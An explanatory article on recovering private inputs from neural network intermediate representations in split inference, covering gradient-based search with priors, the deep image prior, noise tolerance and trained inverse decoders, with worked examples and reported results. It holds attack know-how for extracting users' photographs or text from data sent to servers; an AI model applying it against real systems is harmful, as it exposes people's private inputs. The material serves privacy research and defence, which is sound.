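# Recovering inputs from a neural network's intermediate representations by optimisation or by a trained inverse network

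## What an intermediate representation is and who can see it

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label, by running it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list or grid of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list or grid. An intermediate representation is the output of a hidden layer (any layer before the last) for a particular input. The numbers look meaningless to a person, but they often hold enough information to rebuild the input.

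Researchers first developed techniques for rebuilding inputs as a way to study networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed images from each layer of a classifier to find out what that layer had kept. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, studied the same question with a different technique. Security researchers later used both techniques as attacks, because some systems send intermediate representations to computers that are not supposed to have the input. Recently, some researchers, including Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, have also started to treat inversion as a useful service.

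### One image through a small network

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is small by current standards, and both of those early studies inverted a close copy of it. Its input is a colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels with three values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers. The first layer slides 96 filters over the photograph in steps of four pixels. Each filter covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels and gives a high number where the patch contains a certain pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. This produces a grid of 55 by 55 positions with 96 numbers at each, or 290,400 numbers. The first representation therefore has more numbers than the photograph. It also keeps the photograph's layout, so the numbers in its top left corner depend only on pixels in the photograph's top left corner.

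Later steps discard information. A ReLU step replaces every negative number with zero, and a max-pooling step replaces each small neighbourhood of numbers with its largest. By the end of the five convolutional layers, which slide filters over their input, the grid has shrunk to 6 by 6 positions with 256 numbers at each, and each number depends on a patch of the image 195 pixels wide. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every number in the previous layer. They turn the 9,216 numbers into 4,096, then another 4,096, then 1,000, one for each category of object.

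An engineer can divide the network after any of these layers. The point of division is called the cut layer, and a deeper cut has more layers before it. Newer networks can be divided in the same way. A vision transformer handles an image as a sequence of patches, with one vector of numbers for each. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) cut a vision transformer after a chosen number of its processing blocks. Language models have a similar structure, with a vector for each word or word fragment.

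### Split inference

Dividing a network helps when the device that holds the input, such as a phone or a sensor, lacks the speed, memory or battery to run a large network. Sending every photograph to a server uses bandwidth and gives the server private material. In split inference, the device runs the first layers, called the client part, and sends their output to the server, which runs the remaining layers and returns the answer.

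He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, give these reasons for the design, and add that the representation can be much smaller than the raw input, though its size depends on where the network is cut. In AlexNet, the device would send nearly twice as many numbers as the photograph contains if the cut came straight after the first filters, and about a seventeenth as many if it came after the last pooling step. They also observe that the device usually gets only a few convolutional layers, while the server gets the heavy layers, including all the fully connected ones. The cut therefore tends to fall where the representation still has the photograph's layout and much of its detail.

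The server needs the representation in readable form to run its own layers. Ordinary encryption of the connection therefore hides it from eavesdroppers but not from the server's operator. Without encryption, anyone who intercepts the traffic gets exactly what the server gets. People have often assumed that the photograph is protected because only the representation leaves the device.

He and colleagues assume that the device is trustworthy and that the server does its share of the work correctly, but that the server's operator tries to recover the input. The operator sees no values from inside the device except the representation it sends. Leggio and colleagues also assume an observer who alters nothing in the exchange.

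Split learning, a related arrangement for training a network, gives the server more power than split inference does. The client sends its representation, which this literature calls "smashed data", and the server finishes the calculation and sends back gradients, numbers the client uses to update its weights (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*). A dishonest operator can send false gradients to push the client's part of the network towards representations that are easy to invert. In split inference, the operator sends no gradients to the device and has to work with whatever representations arrive.

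### The reconstruction problem

The client part of the network, f, maps the input x to the representation h = f(x). The attacker holds h, knows something about f, and has to estimate x.

The set of all inputs that produce the same h is the pre-image of h. It usually contains many inputs besides the true one, so even an exhaustive search can't usually identify the true input from h alone. For example, max-pooling outputs 7 for both 3, 7, 2, 5 and 7, 7, 0, 1, and ReLU outputs 0 for both −2 and −50. AlexNet's input photograph takes 1,236,696 bits at eight bits per colour value, while the 1,000 numbers from its last layer take 32,000 bits at 32 bits each. On average, at least 2 to the power 1,204,696 different images must therefore share each last-layer representation.

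Nearly all of those images are coloured static, but some are not. Mahendran and Vedaldi produced five visibly different reconstructions of one photograph from its 1,000 numbers, and the classifier's output was practically the same for all five. When they greatly relaxed the requirement that the result look like a natural image, the reconstructions still matched the numbers very accurately but hardly looked like natural images.

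The attacker therefore needs grounds for preferring one member of the pre-image to another. The prior is whatever the attacker assumes or has learned about what inputs look like before seeing h. It can be as crude as the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, or as rich as a generative model of human faces. Bayes' rule shows where it enters:

p(x | h) ∝ p(h | x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the prior. If f is deterministic, p(h | x) is 1 for members of the pre-image and 0 for everything else, so the best possible answer is the prior restricted to the pre-image and rescaled. Some of the detail in a reconstruction may come from the representation and some from the prior, and the two can't be told apart from the picture alone. Dosovitskiy and Brox, for example, computed simple hand-designed features from greyscale versions of photographs and trained a network to rebuild the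 colour originals. The network quite often gave the sky, sea and grass the right colours even though the features contained no colour, and it occasionally got a colour wrong.

Optimisation-based reconstruction starts from a blank or random input, runs it through the client part, and changes it in small gradient steps until its representation matches h and the input fits the prior. The attacker repeats this search for every new target. Learning-based reconstruction trains a second network, the inverse network, on pairs of public inputs and their representations. Public inputs are ones the attacker already holds that resemble the private inputs but do not include them. After training, the inverse network estimates the input from each new representation in one pass.

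### What access the attacker has

The method an attacker can use depends on their access. Optimising a candidate input with gradient steps requires the weights of the client's part of the network, or of a model that behaves like it. Training an inverse network requires pairs of inputs and representations, so the attacker must have a way to obtain representations.

An attacker with white-box access knows the client part's layers and weights. This can be realistic because many model owners download a published network and deploy it unchanged, as He and colleagues point out. An attacker with black-box access cannot read the weights but can run inputs through the client part and collect the representations, for example when an owner opens the system to outside users. Perera and colleagues' method needs these queries only once, before training, and then works from the stored pairs of inputs and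 representations. It does not require knowing the client part's architecture or which layer produced the representation.

A query-free attacker doesn't have the client part's weights and can't run inputs through it, so the remaining option is to train a shadow model, a substitute that imitates the client part. A server's operator is well placed to do this because it holds the later layers and can check whether the substitute gives correct answers when joined to them.

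Papers differ in what they call a white-box attack. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) uses the term for an attacker who knows the main network's architecture and trains an inverse network on data from the same distribution as the training data, but has no access to an adapter that runs on the device. Knowing the architecture gives an attacker much less information than knowing the weights, so results from two "white-box" attacks may not be comparable.

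### Two other problems with similar names

The phrase "model inversion" causes confusion because He and colleagues use it for attacks on split inference, while others use it for attacks that start from different evidence and aim at different targets.

In gradient inversion, the attacker observes the gradients that participants in joint training share with one another and tries to recover the training examples behind them. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) recovered images accurately to the pixel and text to the word fragment. The search can closely resemble optimisation-based reconstruction, except that it compares gradients instead of representations. But these gradients arise in training, when each private example helps to change the weights. In split inference the weights are already fixed, so the attacker has only the representation to work from.

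In class-level model inversion, the attacker has a trained classifier but no particular person's representation, and searches for an input that scores highly for a chosen class, such as one person's identity in a face recogniser. Fredrikson and colleagues did this to a face classifier in 2015 by adjusting pixels directly, according to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The result is usually a typical member of the class, such as a face that resembles the person without matching any one photograph. In split inference, the device processed a specific input, so the attacker's reconstruction can be compared with that original.

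### Measuring a reconstruction

An experimenter who holds the original can score a reconstruction against it, which a real attacker cannot do. The most common score for images is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel accuracy in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255 it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. Suppose the MSE is 210, so that a typical pixel is off by about 14.5 out of 255. Then 255² is 65,025, dividing by 210 gives about 309.6, and ten times the base-10 logarithm of that is 24.9 dB. Higher is better. At 40 dB the typical error is 1 per cent of the range, and at 20 dB it is 10 per cent.

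The number 210 comes from *Image Quality Assessment* (2004), in which Wang, Bovik and colleagues showed that images with the same PSNR can look very different. They altered one photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210, so all five versions have a PSNR of about 24.9 dB. One version has a uniform shift in brightness and looks fine. Another is blurred, and another has the blocky look of heavy JPEG compression. Their own measure, SSIM (structural similarity), is 0.99 for the brightness shift, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.71 for the blur and 0.69 for the JPEG version.

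SSIM compares two images window by window and averages the results. Within a window, μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightnesses of the two images, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their pixel values, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which is high when the two sets of pixels rise and fall together:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)]

The small constants c and d prevent division by a number close to zero. SSIM reaches 1 only when the images are identical. It can be negative, although many papers describe it as running from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues reached −0.54 by searching for the image with the lowest SSIM at a fixed MSE. He and colleagues treat a reconstruction with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

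LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures perceptual difference, so lower is better. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built it partly because blurring an image changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. LPIPS runs both images through an already trained network such as AlexNet, takes the representations at several layers, and scales the vector at each position to length one. It then weights each channel, squares the differences, averages them over positions and adds up the layers. The channel weights were fitted to a collection of 484,000 human judgments, most of them about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. On those comparisons, people agreed with each other 73.9 per cent of the time. Plain pixel distance and SSIM matched people's choices about 63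 per cent of the time. Distances inside trained networks matched them 67 to 69 per cent of the time, even before Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights. This closes roughly half of the gap between the older measures and human agreement, so LPIPS is a better but still imperfect guide to appearance.

Representation distance measures how far the observed h is from the representation that the client part produces when run on the reconstruction, so it can be computed without the original input. Perera and colleagues use cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two lists of numbers. Mahendran and Vedaldi use Euclidean distance divided by the average distance between the representations of different test images, since a raw distance of 0.1 could be tiny or huge depending on how spread out the representations are. An attacker who can run the client part can compute this score, and optimisation-based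 reconstruction tries to minimise it.

However, a low representation distance is weak evidence that a reconstruction resembles the original image, because every input in the pre-image has a distance of zero. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments on AlexNet, reconstructions from the first convolutional layer were close to photographic, with a normalised error of 10 per cent. Reconstructions from the last layer had a lower error, 8.5 per cent, but only a few visual elements of the original were still recognisable.

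## Searching for an input with the same representation

Training a network adjusts its weights and leaves the examples alone. Optimisation-based reconstruction does the reverse. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote the problem as a single minimisation, and most later attacks keep its form:

x* = argminₓ [ ℓ(f(x), h) + λ · R(x) ]

Here ℓ is the representation distance. R(x) expresses the prior as a number that is low for plausible inputs and high for implausible ones, and λ sets the prior's weight. In the Bayesian account, if the attacker treats any mismatch with h as random Gaussian noise and takes p(x) to be proportional to e^(−λR(x)), then minimising the sum of squared differences plus λR(x) finds the most probable input, up to a scale factor on λ.

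The search itself is a loop:

1. Choose a starting input x, usually uniform grey or random noise.
2. Run x through the client part to get f(x).
3. Compute the distance between f(x) and h, and add λR(x).
4. Work backwards through the client part to find how the total would change if each input value rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradient.
5. Move every input value a small step in the direction that lowers the total, and return to step 2.

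The attacker needs the weights of the client part, or of a shadow model, to carry out step 4. The plain update subtracts the gradient times a step size. Mahendran and Vedaldi added momentum, so each update also includes 0.9 of the previous one, and cut the step size tenfold every few hundred steps. Later attacks mostly use Adam, which also rescales the step for each input value according to the size of its recent gradients.

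For the distance, Mahendran and Vedaldi use the squared Euclidean distance divided by the squared length of h, so that a good match gives a number between 0 and 1 at any layer. Cosine distance is common for newer networks. The attacker can also adapt the distance to an incomplete observation. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026), devices send only part of the representation, and the distance counts only the positions received. If the device sends only the positions of the k largest values, the search raises the candidate's values at those positions and lowers its largest values elsewhere.

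### A two-number example

Suppose the input is a pair of numbers and the client part adds them, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂. If the true input is (1, 2), the attacker sees h = 3. With no prior, the attacker minimises (x₁ + x₂ − 3)², whose gradient with respect to each number is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 3).

The search starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1. The sum is 3 too low, so the gradient is −6 for both numbers, and each rises by 0.6. The new candidate, (0.6, 0.6), has a sum of 1.2. The gradient is now −3.6, and the next candidate is (0.96, 0.96). Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, so the candidates approach (1.5, 1.5). At that point the representation matches exactly, but the input is not the original one.

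More steps would not help, because raising either number changes the sum by the same amount. The search therefore always moves both equally, and their difference never changes. Starting at (0, 1) leads to (1, 2), the right answer, and starting at (4, 0) leads to (3.5, −0.5). All three end points have a sum of 3, so h can't be used to choose between them.

A prior changes where the search ends. Adding 0.1 · (x₁² + x₂²), which penalises large numbers, moves the end point to about (1.43, 1.43). The sum is then only 2.86, because the search accepts a slightly worse match in return for smaller numbers. If the attacker knew that the second number is always twice the first, adding (x₂ − 2x₁)² instead would lead the search to (1, 2) from any start. In a real attack, the prior is rarely that informative.

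### Keeping pixel values in range

An image search without a prior can drive pixel values far outside the range that a photograph can have. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the α-norm against this. After subtracting the average image, they raise the size of each pixel value to the power α and add up the results:

R(x) = Σ |xᵢ|^α, with α = 6

The high exponent makes this term nearly flat inside the normal range and very steep outside it. A pixel at half the limit contributes 1/64 as much as a pixel at the limit, and a pixel at twice the limit contributes 64 times as much. The weight is chosen so that an image with every pixel at the limit would add about 1 to the total, roughly as much as a complete failure to match h.

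### Total variation

Total variation measures how far an image departs from the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar values:

TV(x) = Σ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ]^(β/2)

The sum runs over all pixels. The exponent β determines which kind of edge has the smallest penalty. For example, a row of pixels can rise from 0 to 1 in one jump or in four equal steps of 0.25. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 in both cases. With β = 2, it is 1 for the jump and 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 for the gradual rise, so the search tends to blur edges. With β = 0.5, it is 1 for the jump and 2 for the gradual rise, so the search tends to sharpen edges.

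Researchers who study the statistics of natural images often recommend values of β below 1, since photographs contain sharp edges between smooth regions. But Mahendran and Vedaldi found that even β = 1 produced isolated spikes when they inverted layers that skip positions, as max-pooling does. Such layers constrain the image mainly at scattered points. A small, sharp spike at each point meets those constraints with the smallest penalty, because the penalty for a spike depends on its height and the length of its boundary, and a tiny spike has a short boundary. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but left the image looking washed out.

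He and colleagues used this search to attack split inference and called the method regularised maximum likelihood estimation. It minimises the squared Euclidean distance plus λ times total variation with β = 1, starting from an image with every colour value at 0.5. For shallow cuts they ran 500 steps of size 0.01 with Adam. For deep cuts they ran 5,000 steps of size 0.001, and they recommend a larger λ there because the representation determines less of the image.

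They tested it on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. With a cut after the first convolutional layer, the reconstructed digits had a PSNR of 39.7 dB and the photographs 37.6 dB, and SSIM was above 0.99 for both. With a cut after the second and last convolutional layer of the digit network, PSNR fell to 15.1 dB and SSIM to 0.60. In the photograph network, which has six convolutional layers, SSIM was 0.69 with a cut after the fourth and 0.16 after the sixth, where the reconstructions were hardly recognisable.

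The basic method has changed little. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* starts from grey with a little noise added and runs 1,500 to 2,000 Adam steps of size 0.05, with a total variation penalty and a weak penalty for departing from grey. The attacker keeps the candidate with the lowest total loss, even if it isn't the last one. *Hypersolid* (2026) uses the search to show what a vision network's representations retain. It first optimises an image of 28 by 28 pixels, then enlarges the result and continues, through five sizes up to 224 by 224, with 4,000 steps at each. It also shifts the image at random by up to 32 pixels during the search, which makes patterns that work only at one exact position less likely to survive.

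Searching for an input to a vision transformer requires one more prior, because a direct search over pixels often leaves visible seams where the patches meet. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) therefore adds a term that measures the difference between the two rows or columns of pixels on either side of each seam.

### The deep image prior

Total variation describes only neighbouring pixels. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, found a stronger prior in an unexpected place, the structure of an image-generating network that nobody has trained. Their generator g is convolutional and has about two million weights θ, which start out random. Its input z is a block of random noise that stays the same throughout. The search adjusts the weights instead of the pixels:

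θ* = argmin over θ of ℓ(f(g(z; θ)), h), and then x* = g(z; θ*)

The formula has no R(x) term, and a generator of that size rules out very little, since it can produce almost any image, including noise. The benefit comes from the path that gradient descent takes. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the generator to four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the same photograph with its pixels scrambled, and pure noise. The first two took far fewer steps to fit than the last two. The generator produces natural-looking images early in the search and reproduces noise only late, so stopping early gives an image with natural structure and little noise.

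They saw the same order when they fitted the generator to a photograph damaged by JPEG compression. After 2,400 steps the output had most of the picture without the blocky artefacts, and after 50,000 steps it had the artefacts as well. This is partly because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, which makes patches of its output somewhat similar to one another, as they are in photographs.

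Ulyanov and colleagues then inverted AlexNet with this prior. The images were much clearer than those made with total variation, especially at the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7, where total variation gave noisy images and the deep image prior gave images that were often still interpretable. They also judged their images at least as natural as those from Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained inverse network. They showed pictures for both comparisons but reported no scores.

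In *DISCO*, Singh, Chopra and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to split inference and called it Likelihood Maximization. Against an undefended ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, the reconstructions averaged an SSIM of 0.88 and a PSNR of 31.6 dB. Singh and colleagues consider this attack harder to defend against than a trained decoder because the attacker needs only the weights of the client's part of the network, not example pairs.

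### Why deeper layers are harder to invert

As the cut moves deeper, more inputs share each representation, the objective becomes harder to minimise, and more of the result depends on the prior. These problems need different remedies, and an attacker can partly tell them apart.

The pre-image can only grow with depth. If two images produce the same numbers at one layer, every later layer receives the same input for both and cannot separate them, though it can map more images to the same output. No improvement to the search can therefore distinguish between images that the client part maps to the same representation.

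The objective is also non-convex, so it can have flat regions and dips where the gradient gives no useful direction even though a better candidate exists elsewhere. One ReLU is enough to cause this. Suppose f(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise, the observed value is 2, and the search starts at x = −1. The output is 0 and stays 0 if x changes slightly, so the gradient is 0 and the search never moves. Only x = 2 produces the observed value, so the search fails even though no information was lost. A deep client part chains many such operations together. He and colleagues respond to this problem by using smaller steps and searches ten times as long for deep cuts.

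The final representation distance helps to distinguish these cases. If the distance stays high, the search got stuck, and a different start or step size may help. If it is low but the image is still wrong, the search has found an input in or near the pre-image, and only a better prior can help.

By this test, Mahendran and Vedaldi's early experiments on their copy of AlexNet point mostly to the pre-image and the prior. They inverted every layer for 100 photographs outside the training set, using total-variation weights of 0.5, 5 and 50. For each layer, they chose the weight that gave the best combination of match and appearance. The errors below are normalised representation distances.

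| Layer | Error at weight 0.5 | Weight chosen | Error at chosen weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10.0% | 0.5 | 10.0% |
| conv2 | 12.4% | 0.5 | 12.4% |
| conv3 | 14.5% | 5 | 14.4% |
| conv4 | 14.9% | 5 | 13.3% |
| conv5 | 12.6% | 50 | 25.7% |
| fc6 | 12.4% | 50 | 18.6% |
| fc7 | 12.8% | 50 | 17.1% |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 50 | 8.5% |

With the weight on the prior fixed at 0.5, the match is about as good at fc7 as at conv2, and it is best at the last layer. The search therefore did not get stuck more often as depth increased. However, the deep layers needed a weight a hundred times larger to produce interpretable images, which made the match worse. At conv1 the same increase would have raised the error from 10.0 to 40.8 per cent, because the representation there already determines the image and a strong prior only moves the search away from it.

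Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were all photographic but became steadily fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were composed of parts similar, but not identical, to those in the original image. Reconstructing a photograph of a flamingo from the last two stages produced several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. Features of an abstract pattern were recognisable in the reconstructions from every layer, even though the pattern belongs to none of the network's categories. Inverting only the central 5 by 5 positions of a layer sometimes recovered a much smaller area of the image than those positions can in principle respond to.

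Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, found the same kind of ambiguity when running the search from three random starts. The three results matched the target representation about equally well, but none looked much like the source image. Shu concludes that the start, the prior and the path of the search together determine which of the equivalent inputs the search finds. Shu's alternative method traces a representation back using the network's internal state on the original input, so it is useful for studying a network but not for an attacker who lacks that input.

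The prior's effect is easiest to see when only the prior changes. Lei and colleagues compared total variation with the deep image prior by running searches of 20,000 steps with each on 30 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. One target was a vision transformer from CLIP, a family of image encoders that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Both searches included the term for patch seams, and the search with the deep image prior also included a small amount of total variation. MS-SSIM is SSIM computed at several resolutions and combined.

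| Cut after layer | MS-SSIM, total variation | MS-SSIM, deep image prior | LPIPS, total variation | LPIPS, deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Up to layer 9, the deep image prior is clearly better than total variation, so much of the loss under total variation there comes from the weak prior and not from missing information. At layer 12 this advantage disappears. The same happens on DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, but not on a convolutional version of CLIP. A likely reason is that an untrained generator favours natural texture but contains no information about objects or scenes, which the attacker needs once the representation no longer determines the layout. Layer 12 still holds a good deal of information about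 the image, since a search that used a pretrained image generator as its prior reached an MS-SSIM of 0.67 there.

Researchers can compare several priors to separate what a representation contains from what the prior supplies. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) compares direct pixel search, the deep image prior and a diffusion model, which generates images from noise step by step. It inverts both a network's representations of pictures and estimates of those representations made from recordings of a viewer's brain activity.

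### Recovering inputs from noisy representations

The searches described so far use an input's exact representation as the target. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, tested how far they could move a representation from its true value and still recover the input. They took 64 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and computed their representations in VGG19, a classifier with 16 convolutional layers, and in several sizes of CLIP and DINOv2. They then added random noise to the representations at ten strengths and searched for inputs that matched the noisy targets, using the deep image prior and 10,000 optimisation steps.

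They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and the noisy numbers. A distance of 0.7 is severe. By their formula it requires noise with a variance of

1 / (1 − 0.7)² − 1 ≈ 10.1

times the variance of the representation itself. Even so, reconstructions from VGG19's lower layers stayed within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original pixels.

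Onoo and colleagues call the largest noise distance that still allows recovery within 0.1 the representation size. The averages over photographs fall with depth:

| VGG19 layer | Representation size |
|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 0.81 |
| conv2_1 | 0.78 |
| conv3_1 | 0.73 |
| conv4_1 | 0.40 |
| conv5_1 | 0.11 |

At conv4_1 the standard deviation across photographs is 0.30, so the search tolerates heavy noise for some photographs and almost none for others. At conv5_1 it is 0.17, larger than the average, which suggests that for many photographs the search missed the 0.1 threshold at every noise level.

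Redundancy explains much of the early layers' tolerance to noise. The first layer of VGG19 outputs about 21 times as many numbers as the photograph contains, so each pixel affects many of them. Suppose a client part copies one input number four times, the true value is 1, and noise turns the copies into 1.9, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.9. No input produces exactly that list, so the search settles on the closest match, the average of 1.1. Averaging cancels most of the noise, leaving an error of 0.1, while the individual copies are off by 0.1 to 0.9.

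The deep image prior might also have removed some of the noise by itself, since its generator is slow to fit noise. To check, Onoo and colleagues added noise to the pixels and fitted the generator to the result with no network in between. This gave a representation size of 0.32, well below the values for the first three layers in the table, so the prior alone cannot account for them. They also ran the VGG19 searches on pixels, without the generator, and report that the main finding holds.

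Their result for images of pure random noise is harder to interpret. The representation size was zero at every layer, which they connect with how well the network has learned to handle an input. But the search used a generator that fits noise very slowly, so it might have failed to reproduce these images even from a complete representation.

Search settings also matter a great deal. With the deep image prior, Onoo and colleagues' reconstructions from CLIP were unstable and often a single uniform colour. Lei and colleagues recovered nearly perfect images from the early layers using the same prior on a CLIP model with a different patch size. They used cosine distance, a step size a hundred times larger, twice as many steps and the extra smoothness terms. The early layers of CLIP evidently retain enough information to reconstruct the image, so the uniform images are probably a failure of the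 search.

Onoo and colleagues applied the same method to language models, where the input is a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) that can't be changed in small steps. They gave each token in the vocabulary a score at every position, converted the scores to a weighted mixture of tokens, and ran that mixture through the model. They adjusted the scores during the search, then picked the highest-scoring token at each position. On 64 web texts of up to 256 tokens, they achieved near-perfect recovery from the lower layers of two openly available models, BERT and one version of OPT, at noise distances of up to 0.7. Recovery from GPT-2 was much less robust to noise, though error rates stayed far better than chance over most of the range.

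## Training an inverse network on public pairs

Learning-based reconstruction does most of its work before any private representation arrives. He and colleagues describe three phases for building and using the inverse network, g:

1. Run M public inputs through the client part and store each input xᵢ together with its representation hᵢ = f(xᵢ).
2. Give g random starting weights. Take a small batch of pairs, run the representations through g, and measure the squared difference between each output and the true pixels. Move the weights of g a small step in the direction that lowers this error, and repeat with new batches.
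3. When a private representation h arrives, run it through g. The output g(h) is the reconstruction.

Training minimises the average squared pixel error over the pairs:

L(g) = (1/M) · Σ ‖g(hᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

The attacker trains an inverse network by comparing the pixels of its reconstructions with those of the original inputs, which the attacker has only for public data. Optimisation-based reconstruction compares representations instead, so it can work directly on a private target. Once the inverse network is trained, the attacker has no prior weight or step size to adjust for each target.

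He and colleagues trained inverse networks on images from the same distribution as the target network's training data, but not on the training data itself. When the network was cut after the first convolutional layer, the reconstructions had a PSNR of 40.7 dB for handwritten digits and 49.0 dB for colour photographs. After the last convolutional layer of the digit network, PSNR was 20.8 dB and SSIM 0.80, compared with 15.1 dB and 0.60 for their optimisation search. The six-layer photograph network was harder to invert from its deeper layers. SSIM was 0.68 after the fourth convolutional layer and 0.22 after the sixth, below their threshold for a recognisable image.

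### Why the network returns an average

Several inputs can produce the same h, but g has to give a single output for it. Suppose m is the average of those inputs, with each input weighted by how likely it is. For any output g, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[ ‖x − g‖² | h ] = E[ ‖x − m‖² | h ] + ‖m − g‖²

Expanding the left side also produces a term 2(m − g) · E[x − m | h], which is zero because m is the average of x given h. The term E[ ‖x − m‖² | h ] measures how much the possible inputs differ from one another and does not depend on g. The term ‖m − g‖² reaches its minimum of zero when g = m, so the best possible network under squared error returns m.

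Dosovitskiy and Brox call the average of the inputs that could have produced a representation its expected pre-image. Computing the full distribution of these inputs is not feasible, but a network trained on pairs of inputs and representations can estimate the average. They interpret this estimate as a summary of what the representation determines. Details that all the likely inputs share come out sharp, and those that vary come out blurred.

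A row of three pixels illustrates why an inverse network trained on squared error produces blurry images. Suppose the network can tell from the representation that the row goes from black (0) to white (1) but not where the change happens, so (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are equally likely. If the network outputs one of them, its squared error is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average. If it outputs (0, 0.5, 1), the error is always 0.25. Training therefore favours a grey pixel that appears in neither possible row. Some newer inverse networks avoid this by generating one sharp candidate instead of the average.

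The expected pre-image can also fall outside the pre-image. Suppose the client part outputs the larger of two numbers, the observed value is 3, and the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally likely. The expected pre-image is their average, (1.5, 1.5), for which the client part outputs 1.5. A search would find an input that produces exactly 3. The inverse network does not check its output against h, so the two methods can give different answers even when both work perfectly.

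### The public data supply the prior

An inverse network gets its prior from the public pairs it is trained on. Suppose the client part adds two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, and every public example has x₂ = 2x₁. The attacker then collects pairs such as (1, 2) with sum 3, (2, 4) with sum 6 and (3, 6) with sum 9. An inverse network that outputs one third and two thirds of the sum fits every pair exactly. If the private input is (1, 2), the network receives 3 and correctly returns (1, 2).

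If every public example instead has x₁ = x₂, the best network gives each number half of the sum, so it sends 3 to (1.5, 1.5). If the public set contains both kinds of example, equally often at a sum of 3, the network returns (1.25, 1.75), which follows neither rule. Only the public data differ between the three cases; the client part and the observed value are the same. The inverse network learns the rule from examples, whereas in the search the attacker had to write x₂ = 2x₁ into the objective by hand. This is a great advantage for photographs, because nobody can write down a complete rule for what they look like.

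Dosovitskiy and Brox tested how much of this prior their networks had learned. They made up representations by drawing each number independently at random from the values it takes across 4,096 images. The inverse networks for AlexNet's fully connected layers turned these representations into fairly realistic images, while the network for the last convolutional layer produced images closer to abstract art.

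### Decoders for convolutional networks and vision transformers

An inverse network usually has to turn a small grid or a plain list of numbers into a full image. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this with up-convolutional layers, each of which doubles the height and width of a grid. The layer replaces every value with a 2-by-2 block that has the original value in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It then slides learned 5-by-5 filters over the enlarged grid, which fills in the zeros from the surrounding values.

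Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate inverse network for each AlexNet layer on the ImageNet training set, making between 15 and 60 passes through it. The network for the last layer takes the 1,000 class scores as input. Three fully connected layers turn these into 4,096 numbers, which are rearranged into a 4 by 4 grid with 256 numbers at each position. Five up-convolutional layers then each double the grid's width and height, producing a 128 by 128 colour image. Representations from convolutional layers are already grids, so their inverse networks have no fully connected layers. For the last convolutional layer, the network enlarges a 6 by 6 grid to a 192 by 192 image.

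A vision transformer outputs a vector for each patch of the image, and an attacker can arrange those vectors in a grid. The decoder in *Position Matters* puts 196 vectors of 768 numbers back into their 14 by 14 layout and enlarges the grid in four steps to 224 by 224 pixels. Its SSIM was 0.70, averaged over cuts after each of the first eleven blocks. The decoder depends on every vector being in its original position.

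Lei and colleagues instead took their decoder from the masked autoencoder, a vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden patches of images. The decoder is also a transformer, which takes the vector for each patch, combines information across the vectors, and outputs the pixels of each patch. This suits a vision transformer target, which can spread information about one patch over the vectors of others. During training, Lei and colleagues replaced a random quarter of the vectors with a placeholder, which forced the decoder to use the surrounding vectors and was meant to help it generalise.

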